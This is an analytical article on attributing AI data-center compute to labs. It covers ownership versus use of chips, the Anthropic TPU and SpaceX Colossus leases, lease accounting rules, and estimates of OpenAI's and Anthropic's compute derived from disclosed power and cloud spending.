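Dividing the chips by share of ownership can understate a lab's capacity. If a lab owned 60 percent of a venture and could use every chip, crediting it with 60 percent of them would reflect its financial stake but not the capacity available to it. A tracker should also check whether the venture owns the chips. Investors may own a share of the buildings while the technology company owns all the chips, in which case there are no chips to divide. A loan secured on the chips doesn't change their owner unless the borrower defaults and the lender takes them.

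The question isn't urgent yet at Hyperion, Meta's jointly owned campus in Louisiana. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the first phase would begin operating in January 2028.

### Whether Anthropic has bought TPUs

Public descriptions of Anthropic's TPU deals have given different impressions of whether it is renting or buying the chips. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* announced access to up to one million chips, which sounded like an ordinary cloud rental. A month later, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, wrote that Google was selling TPUs "physically" and described a purchase by Anthropic of more than a gigawatt. Broadcom, the supplier, seemed to confirm this when its chief executive said that Anthropic was purchasing whole racks of TPUs, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21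 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom*.

On this evidence, Epoch AI expected in April 2026 that Anthropic would own 10 to 20 percent of the year's TPU production. It estimated that one gigawatt would be roughly 600,000 TPUv7s. That is about 1.4 million H100e, more than the entire Abilene campus, so the count depends heavily on which company is listed as the owner.

The sales have since begun, but the buyer is a special-purpose company, AI XPV Platform, rather than Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), AI XPV borrows from investors to buy the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, and the first racks were being installed by August. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the prospectus for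 Anthropic's stock market listing, which also describes a lease. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion over five years, far more than AI XPV borrowed, so the commitment presumably covers later deliveries too.

Epoch AI's written rule assigns every TPU to Google, but it covers chips only through 2025, and deliveries for Anthropic had probably not begun by then. The most accurate entry for the leased racks would list AI XPV as the owner and Anthropic as the user. If a table has no row for AI XPV, the racks belong under "Other".

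Anthropic's lease on the TPUs is a weak reason to list it as the owner. OpenAI has a long lease at Abilene, and no tracker lists it as the owner there. Epoch AI does look past the legal structure at Colossus 2, but SpaceXAI owns part of that site, whereas Anthropic only leases the TPUs. Google would be the worst choice, because it neither owns the racks nor rents them out. The choice of owner doesn't affect the user count, which assigns the chips to Anthropic once they are running.

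The buildings that house these chips have different owners again. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites, companies set up by TeraWulf own the buildings. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Dina (2026) reported in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* that Google had made many such promises, worth up to $44 billion by July 2026. Searching filings for Google's name will therefore turn up data centers where Google is only a guarantor.

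The brand of chip is also becoming less useful as evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company other than Google to offer them, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A data center full of TPUs could soon belong to any of several companies.

### Common errors

Perhaps the easiest mistake is to infer a site's tenant from its name. Anthropic may well be the tenant at both "Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle" and "Amazon Madison Mega Site", though only the first name includes it. Colossus 1 is still associated with Elon Musk's lab, but Anthropic now rents it. Project names are also unreliable guides to ownership. As far as Epoch AI knows, neither OpenAI nor the joint venture called Stargate owns a stake in Stargate Abilene.

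Another error is to assume that an anchor tenant, the main customer a company builds a site for, is the site's only user. Amazon built the Indiana campus for Anthropic, but Anthropic may not use every chip there today. The Users field in AI Data Centers lists labs but not how much of a site each one uses. Unless a contract or company statement covers the whole site, the site's full capacity is only an upper limit on what the anchor tenant uses.

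Announced capacity causes the largest errors. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) described New Carlisle as "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of 30 planned buildings were running. The same article gave the campus's eventual power as 2.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimate of the IT power operating at the time was 398 megawatts, so a tally that used the announced figure would have credited Anthropic with more than five times the power it could use. (Some of the difference may be cooling.)

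Some trackers guard against this by reporting each stage separately. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) divides Nvidia chips into deployed, installing and announced. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks sites separately by current and planned power. Planned dates can slip even when the evidence for them is good. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Abilene would pass one gigawatt of facility power in July 2026, but the date in its database is now November.

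## Dividing a data center among several tenants over time

In May and June 2026, SpaceX leased parts of its two Colossus data centers to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, a US startup that builds open-source models. These leases are unusually well documented because SpaceX and Anthropic both had to describe their agreements in filings for their stock market listings.

### A dated ledger for Colossus

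A record of who uses a data center's chips should have an entry for every change, listing the date, the number and type of chips, the owner and the tenant. The AI Data Centers database comes close to this format, and Epoch AI assumes that the quantity of each chip type stays the same until the next record for that type. This works well when one lab uses all of a site's chips of a given type. But at Colossus 2, several tenants use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so each tenant needs a separate series of entries.

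Colossus 1 is the simpler of the two sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the site's first 100,000 H100e to September 2024 and the next 100,000 to February 2025. Adding 30,000 Blackwell chips brought the total to 276,000 H100e in July 2025. Epoch AI lowers the figure to 209,000 for mid-September to early November, while the site was replacing its cooling equipment, so a ledger has to record decreases as well as additions.

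Colossus 2 had 110,000 Blackwell chips (about 278,000 H100e) by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026. By mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated the two sites' combined capacity at about 1.4 million H100e.

Anthropic announced its lease of Colossus 1 on May 6, 2026. It paid a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online, so a tracker could plausibly date the lease from the announcement, first use or the first full payment. Epoch AI uses June 1 because Anthropic had said it would get access within the month. First use is the right choice for counting operational chips, though the June 1 date is an assumption.

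The basic subtraction is short:

1.4 million H100e owned − 276,000 at Colossus 1 ≈ 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI

Epoch AI gives the same 1.1 million, not counting any cloud capacity that SpaceXAI rents from others. That figure is an upper limit, because Anthropic's lease also covers part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's amended prospectus put the whole lease at about 325,000 GPUs. Robonomics' *SpaceX*, an investment newsletter's analysis of the filing, subtracts the 230,000 at Colossus 1, leaving 95,000 at Colossus 2. If those are GB200s, as HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* indicates, they equal about 240,000 H100e. On that assumption, Anthropic had about 516,000 H100e across the two sites, and SpaceXAI had about 880,000, a fifth less than the 1.1 million.

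| Date | Owned by SpaceX (H100e) | Anthropic | Reflection AI | Google | Left for SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 554,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 554,000 |
| April 2026 | 832,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 832,000 |
| June 2026 | 1.4 million | 516,000 | 0 | 0 | 880,000 |
| July 2026 | 1.4 million | 516,000 | 46,000–62,000 | 0 | 820,000–840,000 |
| October 2026 | More than 1.4 million | More than 516,000 | 46,000–62,000 | 278,000 | Unknown |

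The owned totals through July are based on Epoch AI's estimates. The tenants' figures are calculated from the chip counts and prices in their contracts. The June row includes all of Anthropic's Colossus 2 chips, on the assumption that they were all running by the end of the month.

Google's line starts in October, when its full fee of $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs took effect. The contract doesn't prove that Google got all of them. SpaceX had until September 30 to deliver, and WinBuzzer's *Google Taps SpaceX for $920M Monthly AI Compute Deal* (2026) reported that if SpaceX missed the date, Google could terminate after a grace period or accept fewer chips for a lower fee. In late November, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting to the two companies. That suggests the Google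 lease is running, though possibly not at full size.

How much compute was left for SpaceXAI in October is unknown because Anthropic's lease was growing too. If Google's lease were the only one that had changed since July, about 550,000 H100e would have been left. But SpaceX's third-quarter report shows "Customer B" paying an average of about $1.68 billion a month, a third more than Anthropic's original rate. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Bloomberg has identified this customer as Anthropic, though neither company's filings do.

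Anthropic disclosed in its own prospectus on October 26 that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, compared with roughly $45 billion under the original terms. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) notes that SpaceX owns the GPUs.

### Estimating an undisclosed share from its price

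SpaceX's first public description of the Anthropic lease, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted in May, gave a price but no number of chips. The Google contract has both. Epoch AI presumes that Google's 110,000 GPUs are Blackwells, which makes them about 280,000 H100e. Google's price can therefore give a rough size for Anthropic's lease:

$920 million ÷ 280,000 H100e ≈ $3,290 per H100e per month

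$1.25 billion ÷ $3,290 ≈ 380,000 H100e for Anthropic

380,000 − 280,000 at Colossus 1 ≈ 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2

This figure is calculated from two contracts, and neither the companies nor any tracker has published it. It is too low, because the later disclosure of 325,000 GPUs implies about 240,000 H100e at Colossus 2, more than twice as much. Anthropic was paying about $2,420 per H100e per month, a quarter less than Google.

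Several things could explain the gap. Google signed a month later, and Epoch AI had already seen GPU rental prices rise by about 30 percent that year. About 200,000 of Anthropic's chips were older Hoppers, while Google's were probably all Blackwells. Both prices also include processors, memory and other equipment, in proportions that SpaceX hasn't disclosed.

A mistake about the type of chip would cause a larger error than any of these. If Google's GPUs were H100s, Google's price would be about $8,400 per H100e per month. At that price, Anthropic's payment would cover only 150,000 H100e, little more than half of Colossus 1. The mistake would be easy to catch because Anthropic had leased all of Colossus 1.

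The price calculation is more useful as a bound than as an estimate. Assuming Anthropic paid no more per unit than Google, which turned out to be true, its share was at least 380,000 H100e. A tracker could have concluded from this that Anthropic had a substantial part of Colossus 2. Calculating a maximum requires the lowest price Anthropic could plausibly have paid. At the August 2025 survey prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, $1.25 billion a month would rent 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e, or most of what SpaceX owned, so the maximum would have been almost uninformative.

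For the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, price is again the main evidence, because Cape Fear Advisors' account of them gives no chip count. $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e at Google's price, or about 1.3 million at Anthropic's own earlier price. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the two sites to about 2.1 million. Anthropic would then be using 45 to 60 percent of Colossus, and SpaceXAI would have roughly 460,000 to 810,000 H100e after the other leases. These figures could be wrong if the newest capacity was much more expensive, or if SpaceX builds more slowly than Epoch AI expects. Still, a tally of compute by user that subtracted only Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI's total would probably be far off by then.

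Saleem reported in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs* that Reflection would pay $150 million a month from July for GB300s at Colossus 2. Dividing that rent by Google's and Anthropic's prices per H100e gives 46,000 to 62,000 H100e. Robonomics estimated the lease at 140 to 250 megawatts, but it made a unit error by dividing the whole contract's $6.3 billion value by a price per gigawatt per year. Dividing the annual rent of $1.8 billion by the same price gives about 40 to 70 megawatts.

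### Chips, power, buildings, revenue or time

Even when the facts about a lease are clear, a tenant's share of a data center depends on which measure the tracker uses. The table shows Anthropic's share of the two Colossus sites in mid-2026 by four measures. Every chip at Colossus 2 is assumed to be a Blackwell with the speed and power draw that Epoch AI uses for a GB200.

| What the tracker divides | Anthropic's share |
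|---|---|
| Whole data centers | 20% |
| H100e | 37% |
| IT power | 42% |
| Number of chips | 48% |

Anthropic's share by number of chips is higher than its share by H100e because it has all the Hoppers, which are slower than the Blackwells at Colossus 2. Dividing by power also overstates Anthropic's share, though by less, because the Hoppers need more power for the same computing speed. The best method is to take the number of reserved chips of each type and convert it to H100e.

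Power is a reasonable substitute when a company has disclosed nothing else, as long as the tenants have similar chips. Dividing by building is accurate where one tenant has the whole building, as Anthropic has at Colossus 1, but at Colossus 2 it would assign everything to one company.

Revenue is a poor basis for dividing a site because the owner's lab doesn't pay a market rent. Dividing Colossus by rental income would give SpaceXAI nothing and distort the shares of the paying tenants. Under the contracts as they stood in July, Google would eventually pay 40 percent of the three tenants' combined rent for about a third of their combined H100e.

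A tenant's average compute over a year can differ from what it has on a single date. If Anthropic uses Colossus 1 from June 1 to the end of 2026, it will have the site for 214 days. It will have 276,000 H100e there on December 31, but its average for the year will be about 162,000. The year-end figure is the right one for a ranking on that date, while the average is better for judging how much training Anthropic could have done there during the year. The 151 days before June count as SpaceXAI's.

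If the ledger has a column for end dates, it should give the earliest possible exit, because the headline dates for Colossus are misleading. All three leases run into 2029, but Anthropic's and Google's have much earlier exits:

- Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the first agreement could end by early April and the second by the end of May.
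- Google's lease allows either side to give 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, so it could end around the start of April 2027.

Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term of Anthropic's lease, calling it "our request, not Anthropic's". *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the notice period as a way for SpaceX to reclaim capacity if its Grok models need more. The same clause lets the tenants leave if they find cheaper chips. A ledger that showed only "through 2029" would make these leases look as secure as OpenAI's at Abilene.

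### Capacity with no fixed tenant

The Colossus leases are for reserved capacity, which means the tenant pays for an agreed number of chips for months or years, whether or not it uses them. Cloud companies also sell capacity on demand. A customer starts some machines, pays by the hour or second, and releases them when the work is done. The same GPU might run a university's experiment in the morning and a bank's chatbot in the afternoon.

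On-demand capacity has no fixed tenant for a tracker to record. Whoever is using the chips on the day of the count may be gone the next day, and chips that are idle that day have no user. The simplest option is to record this capacity as a pool labeled "cloud customers". Cloud companies don't normally publish each customer's chip-hours, but if they did, a tracker could convert them to an average number of chips over the year. For example, a lab that used 8.76 million H100-hours in a year used an average of 1,000 H100s, even if it used 10,000 at some times and none at others.

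Contracts to spend money on cloud services are harder to classify. A lab may promise to spend $1 billion over several years in exchange for a discount, without reserving a specific number of chips. This commitment is evidence of future use, but trackers have no chips to take out of the pool until the lab reserves or starts using capacity.

The price doesn't reliably distinguish reserved from on-demand capacity either. CoreWeave's list price for GB200s in mid-2026 was $10.50 per GPU-hour, according to Robonomics, while the three-year price in the August 2025 survey was $3.30, partly because prices rose between the two dates. Google's reserved GPUs at Colossus cost it about $11.50 an hour each, which looks like an on-demand price. Google probably paid that much because it needed the chips quickly and took a lease it could leave early. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month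 for AI compute* reported that Google called the GPUs bridge capacity for its Gemini Enterprise service.

### The accounting test for part of an asset

Accountants face a similar problem when they decide whether a company that rents part of something has leased an asset or bought a service. The two main standards are IFRS 16, from the International Accounting Standards Board, and ASC 842, its US counterpart. Under both, a contract contains a lease only if it gives the customer the right to control the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment.

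Paragraph B20 of IFRS 16 and paragraph 842-10-15-16 of ASC 842 cover portions of an asset in nearly the same words. A portion can be an identified asset if it is "physically distinct", such as one floor of a building. A portion that is not physically distinct, such as a share of a fiber-optic cable's capacity, is not an identified asset unless it amounts to "substantially all" of the capacity and so gives the customer substantially all of the economic benefits of using the asset.

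The standards illustrate the difference with a cable that contains 15 fibers. A customer with the right to use three particular fibers has an identified asset. A customer with the right to the same capacity, on whichever fibers the supplier chooses, has no identified asset, and its contract is not a lease.

Even a specific machine doesn't qualify if the supplier has a real right to replace it, meaning that the supplier can in practice substitute another machine throughout the contract and would benefit economically from doing so. A right to replace a broken machine doesn't count. The customer must also have the right to substantially all of the benefits from using the machine and the right to direct its use.

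At Colossus 1, Anthropic has all the capacity of a physically separate data center, so there is probably an identified asset unless SpaceX can move Anthropic's work elsewhere. At Colossus 2, whether there is one depends on details the companies haven't published. A contract for particular racks would resemble the three fibers, while a contract for any 95,000 of several hundred thousand similar GPUs would resemble the share of the cable's capacity. SpaceX calls both parts of the deal "Cloud Services Agreements", but under the standards, classification depends on the rights in the contract rather than its name.

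A compute tracker can borrow the idea of physical distinctness. If a tenant has its own building, hall or racks, the tracker can attach the tenant's name to particular chips and follow them as they are upgraded, moved or shut down. If the tenant only has a right to some number of chips, the tracker should record a quantity from a shared pool. The tracker can also borrow the "substantially all" exception and reasonably count a tenant that has nearly all of a site as the user of the whole site, even if the owner keeps a few racks for testing.

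A count of compute by user should include a tenant's share of a data center even when that share doesn't count as a lease because it has no identified asset. A customer with three fibers' worth of capacity can send as much data as a customer with three particular fibers. Likewise, 95,000 GPUs add the same amount to what Anthropic can train whether or not SpaceX chooses which ones Anthropic gets.

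For the same reason, a tenant's balance sheet doesn't reliably show how much compute it has. Both standards let companies leave leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet. They also treat a lease as no longer enforceable once the customer and the supplier can each end it without the other's permission and without a significant penalty. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that either side could end the Anthropic agreements "without adverse contractual consequences". If the October agreements have the same provision and count as leases, their enforceable terms could be well under a year. Anthropic could then be using a million H100e at Colossus with no corresponding leased asset on its balance sheet.

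## Estimating a tenant's total from power and spending

A list of the data centers that OpenAI or Anthropic uses gives only a minimum for its total compute. Epoch AI estimates that the AI Data Centers database covers about 46 percent of the world's operating AI compute, based on a comparison of the compute at its sites with worldwide chip sales. The database mostly omits sites that opened before 2024, and probably misses many smaller than 100 megawatts. About a quarter of the listed sites have no named user.

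OpenAI's known sites have far less compute than it is thought to use. Abilene was the only Stargate campus operating at the end of 2025, and its two working buildings had about 255,000 H100e, roughly 15 percent of what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was using. Dividing the compute at a lab's known sites by 0.46 wouldn't give a reliable total, because that coverage figure is for the whole world and nobody knows whether it is the same for each lab. The figure's 90 percent range, 30 to 79 percent, also corresponds to multipliers from 1.3 to 3.3.

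Epoch AI therefore starts from company-wide figures. For OpenAI and Anthropic, these are the total power capacity of the data centers each lab uses and its spending on cloud computing.

### From gigawatts to chips at OpenAI

OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, wrote that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A chart from OpenAI, which Epoch AI reproduced, shows that these are year-end figures and that the last one was still an estimate. To convert power to computing capacity, a tracker does this calculation for each type of chip and adds up the results:

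H100e = IT power for that chip type ÷ IT power per chip × H100e per chip

Before using the formula, the tracker has to decide whether 1.9 gigawatts means IT power or facility power, because Friar didn't specify which in the post. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance to IT power, which technology companies quote more often. It also argues that the facility reading leads to a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e. That argument depends on evidence, independent of the power figure, that OpenAI had more compute than this.

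An earlier report offers a little more support for reading the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power. During 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to end the year with about 2.4 gigawatts. That is 1.26 times 1.9, a typical ratio of facility power to IT power, so the two figures could describe nearly the same fleet, with 2.4 gigawatts as its facility power and 1.9 as its IT power. However, OpenAI may instead have missed its target.

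The next input is the mix of chips. An H100, with its share of the server and other IT equipment, needs about 1,453 watts. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt can therefore power 688 H100s, or enough GB200s to provide about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's total would have been about 1.3 million H100e if all its chips had been H100s, and about 2.4 million if they had all been GB200s.

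OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, apart from models made for China. It divides the added power among the chip types according to how much each type needs. Suppose a lab adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip. This method would assign 60 megawatts to the first chip and 40 to the second. Chips from earlier years stay in the total because OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts.

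OpenAI added 1.3 of its 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, while Nvidia's customers were switching from Hopper chips to the more efficient Blackwells. The estimate of OpenAI's compute therefore depends on the assumed deployment lag. If the lag was two quarters, more of the chips that went into service in 2025 were Hoppers, and the same power provided less compute. According to Epoch AI, uncertainty about the lag alone could lower the estimate of compute per megawatt by 17 percent or raise it by 16 percent.

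Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The table shows the median and the 90 percent range at each step.

| Step | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | Fixed |
| Adjustment for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Factor for IT or facility power | 0.99 | 0.73–1.05 |
| Factor for other errors in the figure | 1.04 | 0.90–1.20 |
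| **IT power** | **1,950 MW** | **1,441–2,291 MW** |
| Deployment lag | 1 quarter | 0.5–2 quarters |
| IT power ÷ server power | 1.14 | 1.00–1.35 |
| **OpenAI's compute, end of 2025** | **1.74 million H100e** | **1.25–2.19 million** |

The median works out to about 890 H100e per megawatt. The range for IT power extends further below the median than above it because of the 10 percent chance that OpenAI meant facility power.

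The same method gives 384,000 H100e for the end of 2024, or only 640 per megawatt. OpenAI's power roughly tripled in 2025, but its estimated compute grew about 4.5 times, so tracking power alone would miss a large part of that growth. Rounding also affects the 2024 estimate more, since an error of 50 megawatts is 8 percent of 0.6 gigawatts but less than 3 percent of 1.9 gigawatts.

### From a cloud bill to chips

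The spending method needs two inputs, the lab's spending rate on a given date and the average price it pays:

H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

The calculation uses all 8,760 hours in a year because a lab that reserves a chip pays for it day and night. The spending rate, or run rate, is what the lab would spend in a year if it continued at that day's pace. When a lab is growing quickly, its run rate in December is much higher than its total spending for the calendar year.

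Epoch AI uses this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024 because it has no power figure for that date. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. A smooth curve through those totals gives a run rate of about $4 billion at the end of 2024. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's growth probably came somewhat later in 2025 than a smooth curve implies, so its median estimate is lower, at $3.58 billion.

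The price is harder to establish. One-year rentals of H100s fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. But its bill may have included things other than chips, which would raise the effective price. Epoch AI estimated $1.95 an hour, with a 90 percent range of $1.51 to $2.52.

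$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90 percent range is 145,000 to 298,000. Using the calendar-year total of $2.5 billion instead of the run rate would have given an estimate of about 146,000, which is closer to Anthropic's average for 2024 than to what it had in December.

OpenAI is a useful test because figures are available for both its power and its spending. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025.

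| OpenAI's compute | Power method (90% range) | Spending method (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The 2025 estimates differ by only 6 percent. Neither method can be expected to be that accurate, so some of the agreement is luck. In 2024 the spending estimate is a third higher than the power estimate, which is probably a better guide to how much the methods can differ. Still, the 2025 result is some evidence that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is IT power. If it were facility power, at 1.4 times IT power, OpenAI would have had about 1.2 million H100e, which the spending estimate makes unlikely but doesn't rule out.

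Epoch AI uses the power estimate for both years. That seems right, since OpenAI disclosed the power figures itself, while the spending method relies on guesses about the run rate and the price.

### Anthropic's power, according to OpenAI

The power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2025 comes from OpenAI, its main competitor. According to taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI sent its investors a memo in April 2026 that gave its own capacity as 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. Quartz (2026) relayed the same numbers from Bloomberg and CNBC, but all of these reports describe one memo, so they aren't independent evidence for its estimate.

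OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's size, since both companies were preparing to go public. It may also have had good information, because the two labs share many suppliers. Epoch AI allows for a large error, giving a median of 1.377 gigawatts and a 90 percent range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The low end of that range also covers most of the risk that the 1.4 gigawatts was facility power.

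Nvidia's sales can't serve as a proxy for Anthropic's chip mix, because Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI groups Nvidia's chips and TPUs together at 977 H100e per megawatt because their efficiency is similar. Epoch estimates, mostly from the size of the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, that Trainium2 accounted for 52 percent of Anthropic's power.

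0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 861 H100e per megawatt

1,377 megawatts × 861 ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90 percent range is 842,000 to 1.72 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the power figure. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the median by only 15 percent, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Amazon's figures can be used to check Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power. Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would need about 1.2 gigawatts of IT power. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic was using 58 percent of those chips, which is plausible because it is by far the largest outside customer. The report that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in October 2025 suggests that Trainium2 made up more of Anthropic's power, about 62 percent, which is within Epoch AI's range.

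### Three-quarters of the power for 42 percent of the money

If the memo is right, Anthropic had about 75 percent as much power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Yet its cloud bill for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers four possible explanations:

- Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly toward the end of the year.
- Anthropic may pay less for its compute, because many of its chips are TPUs and Trainiums.
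- Anthropic's chips may do less computing per watt.
- The power figures or the cloud bills may follow different accounting rules.

Efficiency explains only a little of the large gap. Measured in H100e, Anthropic's estimated total is 68 percent of OpenAI's instead of 75 percent.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing helps estimate its run rate at the end of 2025. The filing shows $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first, an annual rate of $13.4 billion. That is about twice Anthropic's average rate in 2025. A smooth curve between the two periods puts the run rate at the end of 2025 at roughly $12 billion.

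But OpenAI's spending was rising too. If it grew smoothly from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, its run rate at the end of 2025 would have been about $24 billion. Anthropic's late growth therefore raises its share of spending from 42 percent to about 50 percent, and the remaining gap must come from prices or errors in the figures.

Epoch AI's estimates can both be right only if OpenAI paid about $1.60 per H100e-hour and Anthropic about $1.15. That discount is believable. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's TPUv7 costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, though Google presumably keeps part of the saving when it rents TPUs to others.

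Anthropic may instead have had less compute than 1.19 million H100e. At the August 2025 survey prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, an annual run rate of $12 billion would rent about 860,000 to 1.05 million H100e. If OpenAI's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic was facility power, the power method would also give about 1 million, using the 1.2 ratio of facility power to IT power that Epoch AI applies to Amazon and Google sites.

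Accounting probably explains less of the gap, at least on Anthropic's side. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 160 percent of its revenue in 2025. On reported revenue of $4.5 billion, that is $7.2 billion, close to the $6.8 billion reported in the press. Anthropic's costs also include the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude to their own customers, while OpenAI's probably exclude the equivalent chips, so counting both companies' costs the same way would widen the gap.

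The spending evidence favors the lower half of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic. The 1.19 million median is reasonable to use in a tally, but 1 million is also defensible. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, reproduces the filing's chart of quarterly compute costs since the start of 2025. Using the fourth-quarter figure would remove most of the guesswork about timing from the $12 billion run-rate estimate.

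### Contracts, idle chips and prices

Both methods include idle chips, because neither a data center's power capacity nor the rent on reserved chips falls when the servers have no work. Friar acknowledges that OpenAI sometimes has more capacity than it uses. Anthropic probably has less unused capacity, since, according to its filing, customer demand exceeds its available compute. For chips rented on demand, the spending method gives only the average number in use.

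The power and spending methods depend on contracts in different ways. The power method requires that the lab report only capacity that is already running and that the tracker know how long old chips stay in the fleet. If OpenAI had given up its oldest chips early, more of its 1.9 gigawatts would have gone to Blackwells and its total would have been higher.

The spending method requires payments to cover the same period as the use of the chips. Deposits and early payments make a lab's compute look larger than it is, while a reduced fee during the first months of a lease, like the one Anthropic paid at Colossus, makes it look smaller. Commitments don't belong in the formula, because a lease adds no usable chips until it starts. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to Global Data Center Hub, and it arranges compute 12 to 18 months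 before the capacity is available.

A tracker also has to find the whole compute bill, because companies usually report the cost of serving customers separately from the cost of research. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). An estimate based only on that cost would have missed most of Anthropic's chips.

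The main advantage of the power method is that it needs no price. In the spending method, any error in the price makes the total wrong too, so a price that is 25 percent too high gives a total that is 20 percent too low. The right price is the average across all contracts in force, many of them signed in earlier years, rather than the price a new customer would pay today.

That average became much harder to guess in 2026. At Colossus, Anthropic agreed to pay about $2,420 per H100e per month, or $3.30 an hour, more than twice the 2025 survey prices. Its second-quarter expense of $5.6 billion would rent between 1.6 and 2 million H100e at the survey prices, but fewer than 800,000 at the Colossus price. A single price therefore no longer gives a good estimate of Anthropic's total. A better method would subtract the Colossus payments from the expense, take the number of chips there from the contract,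 and apply a price only to the remaining spending.

### Capacity figures since the end of 2025

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was the only frontier lab that had disclosed its power capacity over time as of September 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a later total for operating capacity. Most of what they have published since then is about plans, which are easy to mistake for an updated total.

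OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) discusses its commitment to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. Secured capacity includes capacity in buildings that don't exist yet. The "over 8 gigawatts" in the April memo is capacity that OpenAI had identified. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation that puts OpenAI's compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. This five-year total doesn't show how many chips were running in July. Stan also notes that the $600 billion target from February may not have covered the same things.

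Epoch AI cites testimony from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that put the company's compute budget for 2026 at $50 billion. At the 2025 survey prices, that would rent an average of 3.6 to 4.4 million H100e over the year. If the 30 percent rise in rental prices that Epoch AI had seen by May applied to the whole budget, the average would be 2.7 to 3.4 million. Both forecasts assume that OpenAI spends what it planned.

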